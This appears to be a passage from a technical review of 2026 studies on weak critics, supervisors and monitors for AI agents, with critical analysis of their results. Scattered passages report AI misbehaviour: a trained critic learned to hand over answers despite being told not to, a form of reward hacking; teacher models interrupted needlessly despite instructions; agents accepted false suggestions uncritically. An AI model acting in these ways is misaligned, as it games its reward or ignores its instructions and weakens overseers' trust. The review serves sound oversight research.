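Agents also correct many errors without help, which is a reason for a supervisor to notice an error early but wait before objecting. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) identified 1,403 errors by agents working on websites and in desktop applications. The agents recovered from 725 of them (52%), typically within two or three steps, though the share on web tasks was only 33%. In the failed runs analyzed in *SearchAuditor*, by contrast, agents made an average of 16.7 more tool calls after the decisive error without repairing it. That sample leaves out the errors that agents fixed in time to succeed.

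Waiting is safest while the agent is still exploring. In *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) labelled harmful errors in 2,790 long research runs. Searches were common but relatively unlikely to contain such an error, while decisions and final answers were much more likely to contain one. Opening the painter's page does no harm unless the agent then treats the painter as the architect. A supervisor could note the mismatch at once and object only if the next query or the answer relied on that page.

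None of these experiments tested such a delay with a weaker supervisor, and some protocols barely allow one. In HAPS, the teacher never reviews an answer, so its last chance to object may come when the painter's page appears.

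## Weak critics that advise instead of giving verdicts

When the page about the painter appears, a supervisor could tell the agent to check that this Edith Marren was an architect, instead of ruling the search right or wrong. The supervisor doesn't need to know her birthplace to give this advice. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, argue that such advice is easier to give than a label or a verdict. A weak critic only has to suggest a useful direction, such as a condition that the answer overlooks, without misleading the stronger model. The stronger model can then solve the problem, look for other errors and plan the repair.

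### Critiques from a weaker model

In the first test, the strong model answered a question, the weak model wrote a critique of the answer, and the strong model revised its answer in response. Neither model was trained for this, and neither could search. Phi-4-mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, critiqued Phi-4, with 14 billion, on GPQA Diamond (198 graduate-level science questions with four options each) and IFEval (a test of whether replies follow instructions such as a word limit). Qwen3-1.7B critiqued Qwen3-8B on 60 problems from the AIME, a mathematics competition.

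| Test | One try, alone | One try, with critique | Any of 16 tries, alone | Any of 16 tries, with critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 50.5 | 52.0 | 83.8 | 90.4 |
| IFEval | 61.6 | 72.1 | 77.8 | 90.8 |
| AIME | 71.7 | 75.0 | 86.7 | 90.0 |

The one-try scores matter most to a user, because benefiting from 16 tries requires someone who can recognise the right answer. The 16-try scores can also mislead. On four-option questions, random guessing would be right at least once in 16 tries 99% of the time, so critiques could raise the 16-try GPQA score just by making the answers more varied. With one try, the gain is about three questions on GPQA and two on AIME, and either gain could easily be chance. Qwen3-1.7B was certainly the weaker model, since it solved only 40% of the AIME problems alone.

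The gain of 10.5 points on IFEval is too large to dismiss in this way, but it may have little to do with the content of the critiques. Jin and colleagues ran no control in which the strong model revised its answer without a critique, and a model prompted to look again can check a word limit by itself. Their test of bad critiques also suggests that the content mattered little. For each question, they looked for a critique that had turned a right answer wrong and reused it on the strong model's other first answers. With these critiques, Phi-4 still scored 68.3 on IFEval in one try, well above the 61.6 it scored alone.

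On GPQA, where rechecking an answer is less likely to reveal the mistake, the quality of the critique mattered more. Over 16 tries, Phi-4 scored 92.4 with critiques that had turned a wrong answer right and 83.3 with critiques that had turned a right answer wrong. But choosing the good critiques required the answer key, and some of them may have stated the right answer, which would also explain why they helped with answers they were not written for.

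### Training the strong model to do without the critic

Jin and colleagues then trained the strong model to behave as if it had received a good critique. They call the method on-policy critique distillation, where "on-policy" means that the model learns from its own answers. Each round has five steps:

1. The strong model writes eight answers to each training question.
2. The weak model critiques each answer.
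3. The strong model revises each answer using the critique. The program keeps the critique if the revised answer is correct and the critique also passes a check for relevance and usefulness.
4. The program runs the strong model over its original answer with the critique in the prompt, and again without it. At each token, the two runs give different probabilities for what comes next. Training moves the probabilities without the critique towards those with it.
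5. The updated model writes new answers, which will probably contain different errors, and the cycle repeats.

The quantity that training minimises is

L(θ) = (1/|S|) Σ₍ₓ,ᵧ,f₎∈S Σₜ KL( π(· | x, y₍<t₎) ‖ π*(· | x, f, y₍<t₎) ).

Here S is the set of kept examples, x is the question, y is the original answer, f is the critique, and π gives the model's probabilities for the next token after the first t − 1 tokens of the answer. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. The asterisk marks the teacher, a copy of the strong model that is given the critique and held fixed during the update. The weak model only supplies the critique.

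Phi-4's average score on IFEval rose from 61.6 to 68.7, about two-thirds of the gain from giving it critiques at test time. Jin and colleagues had first trained its critic, a version of Phi-4-mini, on 2,500 examples of good replies. For science questions, they trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 129 GPQA questions with critiques from Qwen3-1.7B-Base. Its average score on 121 other questions rose from 38.2 to 42.7 after six passes through the data, but fell back to 39.3 after ten. They report 42.7, which they could identify as the peak only by looking at the test results.

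The third step undercuts the claim that the method can supervise a model on problems the supervisor cannot judge. The weak critic produced some useful advice, but this step uses correct answers to decide which critiques to keep. Anyone with correct answers could train the strong model on them directly, and Jin and colleagues don't compare their method with that or any other kind of training. The step also keeps critiques of answers that were already right, as long as the revision didn't make them wrong.

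### A label for every step

*Process Supervision via Verbal Critique Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chen, 2026) tested a more detailed kind of advice, also without search tools. The supervisor labels each step of a written solution correct, partly correct or incorrect, and explains what to fix. The model that wrote the solution, which Chen calls the actor, then rewrites it and keeps the steps labelled correct. This repeats for up to four rounds.

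Chen compared step labels with a two- or three-sentence general reflection in the style of *Reflexion*, and with the most common of five answers from the actor alone.

| Test and model | Most common of five answers | General reflection | Step labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, GPT-5.4 | 89.9 | 86.4 | 94.9 |
| AIME 2025, GPT-5.4 Nano | 88.9 | 80.0 | 90.0 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming), GPT-5.4 Mini | 41.7 | 37.9 | 50.0 |

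Step labels scored higher each time, but the comparison favours them. Each figure comes from a single run, and those for step labels are the best of four limits on the number of rounds. The supervisor that wrote general reflections saw only the final answer, so the advantage may come from reading the solution rather than from labelling its steps. On GPQA, GPT-5.4 scored 92.8 with no supervisor, and one round of step labels lowered that to 87.9.

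Chen's largest gain is probably not real. GPT-5.4 Nano's score on AIME rose from 26.7 on its own to 90.0 with step labels. But if a model is right 26.7% of the time, voting among five of its answers can raise its score to about 48 at best, even if no two wrong answers agree. Voting raised it to 88.9. The score of 26.7 must therefore be far too low, perhaps because the program cut off or misread some answers. The fair comparison is between 90.0 with step labels and 88.9 with voting, on 30 problems.

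In the table, the supervisor is the same model as the actor, set to a higher reasoning effort. Chen also tested pairs of different models, but the supervisor was weaker in only two of them, both on programming. GLM-5.1, which scored 77.8 alone, supervised Nemotron-3-Super, which scored 78.9, and the best result was 15.4. GPT-OSS-120B, which scored 60.0, supervised the smaller GPT-OSS-20B, which scored 70.0, and the best result was 41.2.

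These losses provide little evidence about weak supervisors, because Gemma 4, which was better than GPT-OSS-20B at programming, lowered its score even further, to 36.3. Chen's explanation is that programming errors often show up only when the code runs, so a supervisor that just reads the code can't describe them. That would make the advice useless, but it wouldn't explain why the actors lost up to four-fifths of the solutions they had got right alone. A fault in how the program extracted code from the rewritten answers seems at least as likely.

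Chen also reports a correlation of 0.90 between the supervisor's lead over the actor and the gain from supervision, which would suggest that weaker supervisors help less. But the published scores for all eleven pairs with a baseline, which include the doubtful AIME and programming results, give a correlation of about 0.64.

### Weaker teachers in 2023

An earlier experiment found that explanations from a weaker model do harm. *Can Language Models Teach Weaker Agents?* (Saha, Hase and Bansal, 2023) mainly studied strong teachers with weak students, but it also reversed the roles. Students normally wrote an explanation and then an answer. When the teacher intervened, its explanation replaced the student's, and the student wrote only the answer.

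On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several facts, Flan-T5-XL scored 68.1 with its own explanations and 61.9 with those of the smaller Flan-T5-Large, which scored 58.5 alone. LLaMA-65B fell from 77.6 to 69.1 with explanations from LLaMA-7B, which scored 61.1 alone. Both stronger models lost at least half of their lead over the weaker ones. They had little chance to avoid this, because when they were given the weaker model's explanations, they wrote none of their own for comparison. In the experiments by Jin and colleagues, the strong model keeps its first answer and reads the weak model's comments alongside it, which may be why weak advice did less damage there.

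The weaker teacher became useful when it chose which questions to explain. From a few examples of the student's behaviour, it estimated the probability the student would assign to the right answer with the student's own explanation and with the teacher's. It then explained the questions where it expected its explanation to raise that probability most. Explaining 20% of the questions raised Flan-T5-XL's score from 68.1 to 70.9, and explaining 60% raised it to 72.6. With the student's actual probabilities instead of estimates, explaining 20% would have raised the score to 79.9. So the weak teacher could help on many questions but had difficulty identifying them. Both ways of choosing questions require the right answer, and Saha and colleagues did not test a weaker teacher without it.

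They also tried to make a teacher do harm, this time with the stronger model teaching the weaker one. When the teacher intervened where the expected utility was lowest, Flan-T5-Large's accuracy fell from 58.5 to 50.8, which is about chance level. The explanations were ordinary, but the teacher gave them in the wrong places. False explanations did much less damage. When the teacher imitated examples with false facts but still picked helpful moments, the student scored only one to three points lower than with honest explanations at most levels of intervention, and still did better than on its own.

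### An adviser trained for search agents

*Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (Polezhaev, Liskavets and colleagues, 2026) extends this kind of advice to search agents. Its critic, Caddie, is a version of Qwen3-4B that writes a short analysis of the run so far and suggests what to do next. The agent decides when to ask for advice, up to three times per question, but can't ask the critic a question of its own.

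To train the critic, the researchers ran an agent to a randomly chosen step and had the critic write 16 pieces of advice. The agent then continued from that step once with each piece. If Rᵢ is the agent's final score after advice i, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the 16 scores, the advice receives the credit

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − μ)/σ.

Training makes the critic more likely to give advice with positive credit and less likely to give advice with negative credit, while the agent stays unchanged. It requires the correct final answers, but no step labels or human-written example critiques. The agent used during training was also Qwen3-4B.

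The table gives success rates on 200 questions from MuSiQue, a dataset similar to HotpotQA but harder, whose questions need two to four facts. Each agent answered every question eight times. The agents searched either Wikipedia or 20 passages supplied with each question. Without a critic, Qwen3-4B itself scored 21.6% with the supplied passages and 10.4% with Wikipedia, so it started as the weakest model in the test.

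| Agent and source | No critic | Untrained Qwen3-4B | Untrained Kimi K3 | Trained Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, supplied passages | 28.4 | 34.8 | 36.0 | 41.6 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, supplied passages | 46.6 | 45.3 | 41.1 | 55.9 |
| Kimi K3, supplied passages | 38.6 | 34.4 | 30.2 | 51.0 |
| Qwen3-30B, Wikipedia | 19.9 | 20.5 | 20.1 | 20.8 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, Wikipedia | 26.7 | 23.7 | 21.4 | 27.5 |
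| Kimi K3, Wikipedia | 20.1 | 19.8 | 18.8 | 26.3 |

With the supplied passages, the trained critic raised all three agents' scores by 9 to 13 points, the best evidence so far that a small model can improve a larger search agent. With Wikipedia, only Kimi K3 gained more than a point from the trained critic. The untrained critic, a better test of an ordinary weak supervisor, lowered four of the six scores and clearly helped only Qwen3-30B. Kimi K3 is more capable than the untrained critic but lost more from its own advice than from the critic's, so skill at the task does not seem to be what makes a good adviser.

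It is less clear that the trained critic was still the weaker model. In a separate experiment, Polezhaev and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to answer MuSiQue questions directly, and it scored 49.7 with the supplied passages, well above Kimi K3's 38.6. A critic with similar training may also be better at these questions than the agents it advises, but the researchers did not test how well the trained critic answers questions alone. Some of its advice may also have helped because the agents were limited to 8,192 tokens per run. Telling an agent to stop searching and answer could have saved runs that were about to reach that limit.

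In some cases the critic's advice was the answer. One question from DeepDive, a set of hard web-search questions, asked for the title of a 2019 paper, and the agent had already found it. The untrained critic told the agent to verify an author's affiliation, and the agent used the rest of its budget doing so and never submitted a valid title. The trained critic told it to submit the title and quoted it in full, although it had been instructed during training not to answer the question. That advice was better because the critic recognized that the answer was right.

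The same tendency was stronger on mathematics problems, where the agent has nothing to look up. After a few hundred training steps, the critic increasingly wrote out solutions for the agent to follow. Polezhaev and colleagues point out that giving the solution is the best strategy under their reward. If the agent always copies what it receives, a correct solution earns a score of 1 every time, and no hint can earn more. Giving the solution is harder on search tasks because the critic usually lacks some of the facts, but the DeepDive example shows that it still happens.

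A critic may also need retraining as its agent improves. The Qwen3-4B agent that scored 49.7 gained only 2 points when paired with the critic trained on its earlier version, compared with 13.9 points when paired with a critic trained with the improved agent.

### When the stronger model follows bad advice

When a critic comments on every answer, the strong model must decide which comments to act on. The approach therefore requires less judgment from the weak model only if the strong model can make those decisions well.

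*XYEval* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether strong agents can do this by adding a plausible but wrong suggestion to the tasks in six existing benchmarks. Each suggestion was phrased as a user's opinion, not an order. For most of the benchmarks, a model that had seen the right solution wrote the suggestions. Accuracy fell in 29 of 30 comparisons across five models.

| Benchmark | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
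|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 67.4 → 36.0 | 67.9 → 61.7 | 76.5 → 58.0 |
| MCP-Atlas (finding and combining information with tools) | 79.6 → 58.8 | 80.0 → 75.2 | 77.8 → 61.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions, no tools) | 46.8 → 41.5 | 45.5 → 41.6 | 45.4 → 38.2 |

Models that were good at a task were not always resistant to the suggestions. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 scored almost equally on Terminal-Bench without the suggestions, but with them Gemini's score fell five times as much as Claude's. Of these benchmarks, MCP-Atlas is the most similar to question answering with search, and its suggestions included wrong search directions.

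Agents can recover from bad advice when they have a reliable way to test it. Wu and colleagues ordered agents to follow the wrong suggestion every time on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. The agents still fixed 50% to 61% of the bugs because they could run the code and see what failed. A search agent can check a suggestion against a page, but it has no equivalent of a test suite to run on its final answer.

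In more than half of the cases where an agent followed a bad suggestion (up to 89% for GPT-5.5), it accepted the suggestion as fact without evaluating it. A general warning about misguided requests reduced Gemini 3.1 Pro's loss on Terminal-Bench from 47% of its score to 18%, but made no difference on SWE-bench Verified. Naming the false suggestion nearly eliminated the loss on both benchmarks, but this requires already knowing that the suggestion is wrong.

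Agents may defer more to a user than they would to another model, so these figures probably overstate the harm from a bad supervisor. But Polezhaev and colleagues told their agents to check the critic's advice against the evidence, and the agents still followed most of it at least in part. When the small critic interrupted MiniMax, it also did worse with written explanations than with generic warnings.

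An objection without advice can do more harm than good even if it is usually right. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) reports that when researchers told a chemistry model its answer was wrong, it abandoned 22% to 32% of its right answers, depending on which of three training stages it was at, and corrected only about 6% of its wrong ones. By the break-even rule for interruptions, an objection to this model would have to be right about 80% of the time to be worth making. Useful advice lowers that threshold by raising the share of wrong answers that the model can correct.

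### When it resists good advice

Good advice can help a great deal. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), feedback describing a problem with a reply raised the share of problems fixed from 70% to 89% for a large model and from 26% to 53% for a small one. The large model gained less because it already fixed more problems without help.

Yet models often fail to use even very good advice. In *Feedback Friction*, GPT-4.1 mini could see the right answer when it wrote the feedback, and a program hid that answer from the model being corrected. The models had up to ten tries and no search tools. Claude 3.7's failure to act on clear and accurate feedback caused 63% to 100% of the errors that remained after ten tries, depending on the test and on whether it reasoned at length. Most of the other errors came from poor feedback.

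The results did not support the obvious explanations for why models resist feedback. Models were no more likely to keep a wrong answer when they had given it with high confidence or when the question was about well-known people and places, and different models resisted on different questions. Detailed feedback still worked better than only saying that the answer was wrong. It raised Llama 4 Maverick's final score on the 2024 AIME by 27 percentage points, or eight problems. Discarding answers that the model had already tried also helped, but not enough to close the gap.

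This is consistent with the finding that models give up right answers too easily. Almost any change to a right answer makes it wrong. A model that starts with a wrong answer has to find the right one, and it may instead switch to another wrong answer or return to its first.

*Feedback That Backfires* (2026) found that small agents that use tools repeated a failed command word for word on 19% of items after reading the error message, although none of them would have chosen that command before the attempt. Most of the effect came from the model's tendency to copy a command that was in the record, and the error message did not reduce that tendency. The student that sent the same Pete Rose query three times may have done something similar, in which case another Rethink would not have helped. Advice that quotes the failed search could make a repeat more likely.

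Giving the critic the right answer doesn't guarantee good advice either. In *Learning from Supervision with Semantic and Episodic Memory* (2025), critics that had seen the correct answer sometimes still argued from their own mistaken belief. The researchers therefore made each critic restate the correct answer and say whether the other model's answer matched it before explaining anything. A supervisor that reads search results could do the same with the passage it relies on, so that its advice is based on the page about the architect rather than on what it remembers about Edith Marren.

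## Deciding when to step in and what to say

Most of the supervisors described so far gave feedback at fixed points, such as after every search or at the end of a run. A supervisor that stepped in only when it was likely to help might spoil correct work less often. Of four recent designs, one lets the teacher decide when to step in, one uses fixed rules, and one learns from measured results. The fourth never interrupts and instead chooses among the agent's possible next actions. Only the fourth has been tested with a supervisor weaker than the agent, and that supervisor had learned from a stronger model.

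### Teachers that almost always interrupt

*AI Assistants Overassist* (Teo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) let the teacher choose when to step in. A student, Qwen2.5-7B, first worked through each problem alone and wrote out its reasoning. A program revealed this reasoning to the teacher 50 characters at a time. After each piece, the teacher could wait or send a message, but it could send only one. The student then resumed from that point with the message in its record. The 1,500 problems were split equally among code debugging, mathematics and brain teasers, and each teacher went through them three times.

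None of the four teachers was weaker than the student, and all of them could read the reference solution. In a small extra test, GPT-5.2 taught a copy of itself, again with access to the solution.

The teachers interrupted 90% of the runs. The table gives the percentage they interrupted among problems that the student had already solved alone.

| Teacher | Code | Mathematics | Brain teasers |
|---|---|---|---|
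| GPT-5.2 | 100 | 95 | 100 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 96 | 74 | 68 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74 | 13 | 26 |

This comes to about 78% of the runs that would have ended in a right answer, weighted by how many problems the student solved in each subject. Nearly four in ten interruptions were therefore needless.

On code and brain teasers, GPT-5.2 and GPT-OSS-120B usually commented after the student's first 50 characters, when there was hardly any reasoning to judge. One puzzle, whose answer is "be true to yourself", lists words that change letter by letter from BEETROOT to YOURSELF. GPT-5.2 interrupted before the student had finished its first sentence and told it that BEETROOT sounds like "be true to". A human teacher on the same puzzle read the student's whole argument, then suggested saying the phrase out loud.

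The set-up did not discourage early messages, since sending one carried no penalty and leaving one unused earned no reward. Even when the prompt said to intervene only if truly necessary, GPT-5.2 still interrupted every code-debugging run, at about the same point. People were more selective than the models. On 30 brain teasers, people interrupted 74% of the runs and the models interrupted 94%. On the six that the student had solved, people interrupted 37% and the models 72%.

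Most of the needless interruptions did no harm. Of all interruptions, 5.4% turned a right answer wrong and 25.5% turned a wrong answer right. Among the interrupted runs, the teachers therefore spoiled about 14% of the answers that would have been right and corrected about 41% of those that would have been wrong. Counting the runs they left alone, the recovery rate was about 0.40 and the disruption rate about 0.11. By the break-even condition, interventions with these rates would raise the accuracy of any student that fails more than about 22% of its problems. This student failed 57%, and its accuracy rose from 43% to about 61%. Some of the changes in both directions are probably ordinary variation, since the student ran at a temperature of 0.7, and the experiment had no rerun without a message to measure that variation.

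A weaker supervisor could not count on a recovery rate like this, because the teachers often gave away the answer. On the 30 brain teasers, 59% of the models' messages gave away all or nearly all of the solution, compared with 35% of people's. In code debugging, the student gained more when it had to answer right after reading the message than when it could reason further. If a supervisor without the solution had a recovery rate of 0.10 and spoiled as many right answers as these teachers did, the break-even failure rate would rise from 22% to 53%, and this student would gain less than one point.

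Teo and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether help teaches the student anything. It didn't seem to, since the student's accuracy on related problems changed by at most four points in either direction. That is a serious drawback for a human learner, but a smaller one for an agent that starts every question afresh.

In a second version, the teachers saw the whole run, including whether the final answer was right, and chose where to insert a message. They interrupted 54% of all runs and fewer than 3% of the successful ones, and only 1.2% of their interruptions spoiled an answer. Teo and colleagues call these interruptions the most helpful because the average gain per interruption rose from 0.20 to 0.30. Averaged over all runs, including those the teachers did not interrupt, the gain is about 16 points, slightly less than the 18 points from interrupting nearly every run.

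Knowing the outcome removed most of the harm but did not help the teachers fix more errors. Teachers that knew the outcome corrected about 32% of the wrong answers they interrupted, compared with 41% for those that did not. The informed teachers also stepped in much later, on average just over halfway through the reasoning, when the student may already have been committed to a wrong approach. Teo and colleagues had to discard nearly a quarter of the interruptions, and these estimates assume that those would have worked as well as the rest.

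### Rules that decide when to call the supervisor

A program can restrain a supervisor when an instruction does not. In *Stop Wasting Your Tokens*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) placed a filter of simple rules in front of their supervisor, SupervisorAgent. The filter uses no language model, so running it after every step takes almost no compute. If no rule applies, the agent continues without the step reaching the supervisor. The table gives the rules for GAIA, where the small critic did so much harm.

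| What triggers the supervisor | What it may do |
|---|---|
| A tool or a piece of code returns an error | Correct the result, add guidance, or ask a separate agent to verify something |
| Every eighth step, or five identical tool calls in a row | Approve, or add guidance |
| A result is longer than 3,000 characters | Replace it with a shorter version |
| A sub-agent hands in its final report | Replace it with a shorter version |

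The supervisor adds its guidance to the end of the result the agent is about to read, at most twice per sub-task. The main tests used smolagents, the framework from the small critic's experiment, here with several agents that divide up the work. The agents and the supervisor all ran on GPT-4.1 for GAIA and on Qwen3-32B for five other benchmarks, so the supervisor was no weaker than the agents.

With the supervisor, the system used about 371,000 tokens per task on GAIA, including the supervisor's own, instead of 528,000, a reduction of 29.68%. It solved 84 of 165 tasks (50.91%) both with and without supervision, but with supervision it solved two fewer tasks at the middle level of difficulty and two more at the hardest.

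The supervisor may have caused some tasks to fail even though the totals were equal. Lin and colleagues do not report how many tasks it rescued or spoiled. With 165 tasks, the comparison could also miss a real difference of several points in either direction. The supervised system took 321 seconds per task instead of 234.

Shortening long results produced about half of the token savings and nearly all of the delay. Without it, the system saved 16% of tokens and took about as long as it did unsupervised. Removing error correction lowered the number of solved tasks to 79, and removing guidance lowered it to 80. Lin and colleagues conclude that both are necessary for accuracy, but differences of four or five tasks could easily be due to chance.

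The token saving rose to 50% on the 30 tasks that used the most tokens, and the system solved 14 of them instead of 12. If Lin and colleagues chose these tasks by their token use in the same unsupervised runs, part of that saving would appear in any second run, even without supervision, because some of the first runs were long by chance.

Rewriting what the agent reads gives the supervisor a lot of power. If it shortened the page on Edith Marren and dropped the mention of Tolby, the agent couldn't tell that anything was missing. On DROP, a reading comprehension test, F1 fell from 81.1 to 79.8, and Lin and colleagues suggest that small losses like this come from cutting too much. They also found that agents use text that looks like clutter, such as page formatting and notices that a page continues.

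The rules cannot detect a wrong step that looks orderly. When the agent opens the painter's page, nothing returns an error, no action repeats, and the passage is short. One of the paper's examples has a similar error. The agent had to identify the brand of some dog harnesses in a photograph and find a story on the company's website. Without a supervisor, it searched the wrong company's site, paged through the blog and gave up. In the supervised run, it was paging through the right company's blog when a rule triggered the supervisor, which told it to search by date instead, and it found the story. The advice probably saved many steps, but the agent seems to have identified the right company before the advice, and none of the rules checks whether the agent has the right company.

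### Measuring what help achieves at every step

Fixed rules can detect that an agent is stuck, but not whether help would change the result. Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *From Uncertainty to Action*, measured the effect of help directly. They let an agent finish a task alone, then replayed the run up to a given step, inserted one message, and let the agent continue to the end. They did this at every step except the last, with four kinds of help. The 1,864 original runs produced about 82,000 continuations.

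The four kinds of help were:

- **Reflection:** the agent's own model compares its progress with the goal.
- **Critique with a corrected step:** a critic checks the work in a copy of the environment, then explains what is wrong and supplies the next action. It stays silent if it finds no fault.
- **Substituted action:** a stronger model writes the next action, and the agent must carry it out unchanged.
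- **Notes on known failures:** an adviser reads a list of mistakes that the agent made on training tasks, and sends a diagnosis and next steps along with the list.

The agents were Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.6-35B. The critic and the adviser ran on the agent's own model, and the substituted actions came from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so none of the tests used help from a weaker model. The tasks came from ALFWorld, AppWorld (where the agent writes code to operate simulated apps) and WebShop (where it buys a product that fits a description), and none of them were question answering.

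Helping at a random step was risky. In AppWorld runs that would have succeeded without help, it lowered the success rate by up to 14 percentage points for Gemma and 32 for Qwen, depending on the kind of help.

Li and colleagues then looked for signals of when stepping in would help. They calculated 14 measures of uncertainty from the probabilities the agent's model gave to its own words. Together, these measures separated failed runs from successful ones with an AUROC of up to 0.73, but no single measure reliably identified the step where help was most useful.

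Finding the agent's first mistake did not reveal the best time to help either. In AppWorld runs that help could rescue, the first step judged wrong usually came in the last third of the run, but help was most useful in the middle. Help also improved results less at steps judged wrong than at steps judged correct. A supervisor that objects as soon as it sees an error, as the HAPS teacher is supposed to, may therefore object too late. It is less clear that this applies to a HotpotQA run with three searches, because a run that short has few steps between its beginning and end.

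Their monitor, called VoS (value of steering), learns from the continuations. For each kind of help, a regression predicts how much a message at step t would change the final score:

V(t) = E[score with help at t − score without help | uncertainty measures].

The monitor picks the step with the highest predicted gain and intervenes only if that gain reaches a threshold. Li and colleagues set the threshold by limiting the share of successful training runs that the monitor may disturb. With a limit of 10% and 100 successful training runs, only ten of those runs would contain a step that reaches the threshold. The program chooses the limit, between 5% and 30%, that gives the best score on the training runs.

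VoS can intervene during a run, or go back to a chosen step after the run ends. The table gives scores for both options, each using the notes on known failures.

| Task and agent | Alone | Help after the run | Help during the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, Gemma | 69.0 | 73.4 | 73.6 |
| AppWorld, Qwen | 65.5 | 66.5 | 66.6 |
| ALFWorld, Gemma | 74.5 | 85.2 | 82.6 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen | 52.5 | 78.4 | 71.1 |
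| WebShop, Gemma | 66.7 | 72.3 | 72.6 |
| WebShop, Qwen | 62.5 | 67.1 | 65.6 |

The average gain was 7.8 points. Qwen's gain on AppWorld amounts to two or three tasks and could be chance, but the ALFWorld gains are too large to be chance. Interrupting every run once lowered Qwen's AppWorld score by 9.9 points. Removing the limit on disturbing successful runs reduced VoS's gains in nine of the twelve settings.

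Li and colleagues also ran a control that the small critic's experiment lacked, in which the program goes back to the same step and lets the agent continue without a message. On ALFWorld, going back without a message accounts for about half of Gemma's 10.7-point gain after the run and a third of Qwen's 25.9-point gain. On AppWorld, the message seems to account for all of the gain.

The monitor was better at learning when to help than at learning which help to give. The next table shows Gemma's gains in points when the monitor acted after the run.

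| Help | AppWorld | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes on known failures | 4.5 | 10.7 | 5.5 |
| Reflection | 0.8 | 8.0 | 2.6 |
| Critique with a corrected step | 2.2 | 5.6 | 5.1 |
| Substituted action | 1.9 | 5.5 | 4.6 |
| Whichever help has the highest predicted gain | 3.5 | 9.2 | 4.7 |

Choosing among the four options at each step did no better here than always using the notes. The notes also worked better than the stronger model's actions, even though the agent's own model wrote the accompanying advice. Knowing how this agent usually fails may help more than being better at the task. But the comparison isn't quite fair, because the notes stay in the agent's record for the rest of the run, while a substituted action changes only one step.

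A weaker supervisor could also use such notes. For example, a note on the lighthouse agent might be that it tends to accept the first page with a matching name. To write these notes, someone would first have to collect the agent's failures on questions with known answers.

The monitor itself would be harder to reuse. It needs a new set of continuations for each agent and type of task, as well as the agent's word probabilities, which developers of closed models often don't provide. Asking the agent how confident it is would be easier, but Gemma reported complete confidence at 86% of its steps.

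### Choosing an action before the agent takes it

A supervisor can choose the agent's next search instead of objecting to one. In *Re²Search++*, a system for answering questions by search, the agent proposes ten possible next actions, each a query or a final answer. A critic scores them, and the program carries out the highest-scoring one. The agent never reads any criticism, so a false alarm can't prompt it to revise a correct answer. The critic can still do harm by giving the top score to a poor query, or to another search when the agent has proposed the right answer.

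In *Supervising the search process produces reliable and generalizable information-seeking agents* (Xiong, Jin and colleagues, 2025), the agent drafts an answer with its reasoning at each step, looks for the first claim that its search results don't support, and turns that claim into a query. In the lighthouse example, an agent that drafted "Edith Marren, born in Kesten" from memory would first have to check that Marren was the architect.

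The critic learns from comparisons between actions, which Xiong and colleagues built in four stages:

1. An agent running on Llama-3.1-8B works through 1,000 training questions and proposes several actions at each step.
2. GPT-4o ranks the actions. It considers whether the record already contains enough to answer, whether a query would supply something missing, and whether it repeats an earlier one.
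3. The program keeps only runs that end in the right answer.
4. The critic, also based on Llama-3.1-8B, learns to give the preferred action in each pair the higher score.

Training on such pairs usually minimises

L = −log σ(r(s, a⁺) − r(s, a⁻)),

where s is the question and the record so far, a⁺ is the preferred action, a⁻ is the other one, r is the critic's score, and σ turns the difference into a probability between 0 and 1.

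The ranking prompt instructs GPT-4o to assume that the agent has no information beyond its search results. An answer from memory should therefore rank below a search, even if the answer is correct. This pushes the agent to search, much as the small critic's early interruptions did, but without a warning that might confuse it.

In an early version of the system, the critic helped a ReAct agent most, raising its average F1 by 25.6% across four tests: HotpotQA, two similar question sets, and MedQA, which has multiple-choice questions from medical exams. The critic did not help a model that answered directly without searching. Gains shrank as the number of candidate actions grew.

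Xiong and colleagues also tested choosing candidates at random on MedQA, because having more candidates might help even if the critic chose between them badly. The table compares random choice with critics trained in three ways. Agreement is the share of comparisons on which the critic sided with medical experts.

| How the program chose | Agreement with experts | MedQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Critic trained only on final results | – | 66.77 |
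| At random | 50.00 | 68.26 |
| Critic trained on trial continuations from each step | 71.03 | 68.34 |
| Critic trained on GPT-4o's rankings | 85.85 | 71.96 |

These scores are consistent with the standard MedQA test set of 1,273 questions. If the test used that set, the critic trained on GPT-4o's rankings got 47 more questions right than random choice did, a difference of almost three standard errors. The critic trained only on final results did no better than random choice. This is a reason for caution about the small critic discussed earlier, which Vasudev and colleagues also trained on final results.

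Trial continuations were poor training data here, although Li and colleagues found measured outcomes very useful, partly because the two methods measure different things. Xiong and colleagues' continuations estimate how likely the agent is to succeed after an action, while those of Li and colleagues estimate how much the result changes when the agent gets help. Outcomes on multiple-choice questions are also a noisy measure of how useful a search was, because an agent can guess correctly after a useless search.

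The Llama-based critic raised the MedQA accuracy of a stronger agent, GPT-4o-mini, from 76.8% to 78.1%, and improved its scores on the other three tests. The critic's underlying model was weaker, since the Llama agent scored only 71.96% on MedQA even with the critic's help.

This is modest evidence for weak supervision. The MedQA gain is about 17 questions, or just over one standard error, though improvement on all four tests makes chance a less likely explanation. There was also no random-choice control for GPT-4o-mini. The larger difficulty is that GPT-4o, which ranked the training actions, is stronger than GPT-4o-mini, so the critic may have been passing on a stronger model's preferences. A cleaner test would guide GPT-4o-mini with a critic trained on Llama-3.1-8B's own judgments, which Xiong and colleagues also compared as a source of training data.

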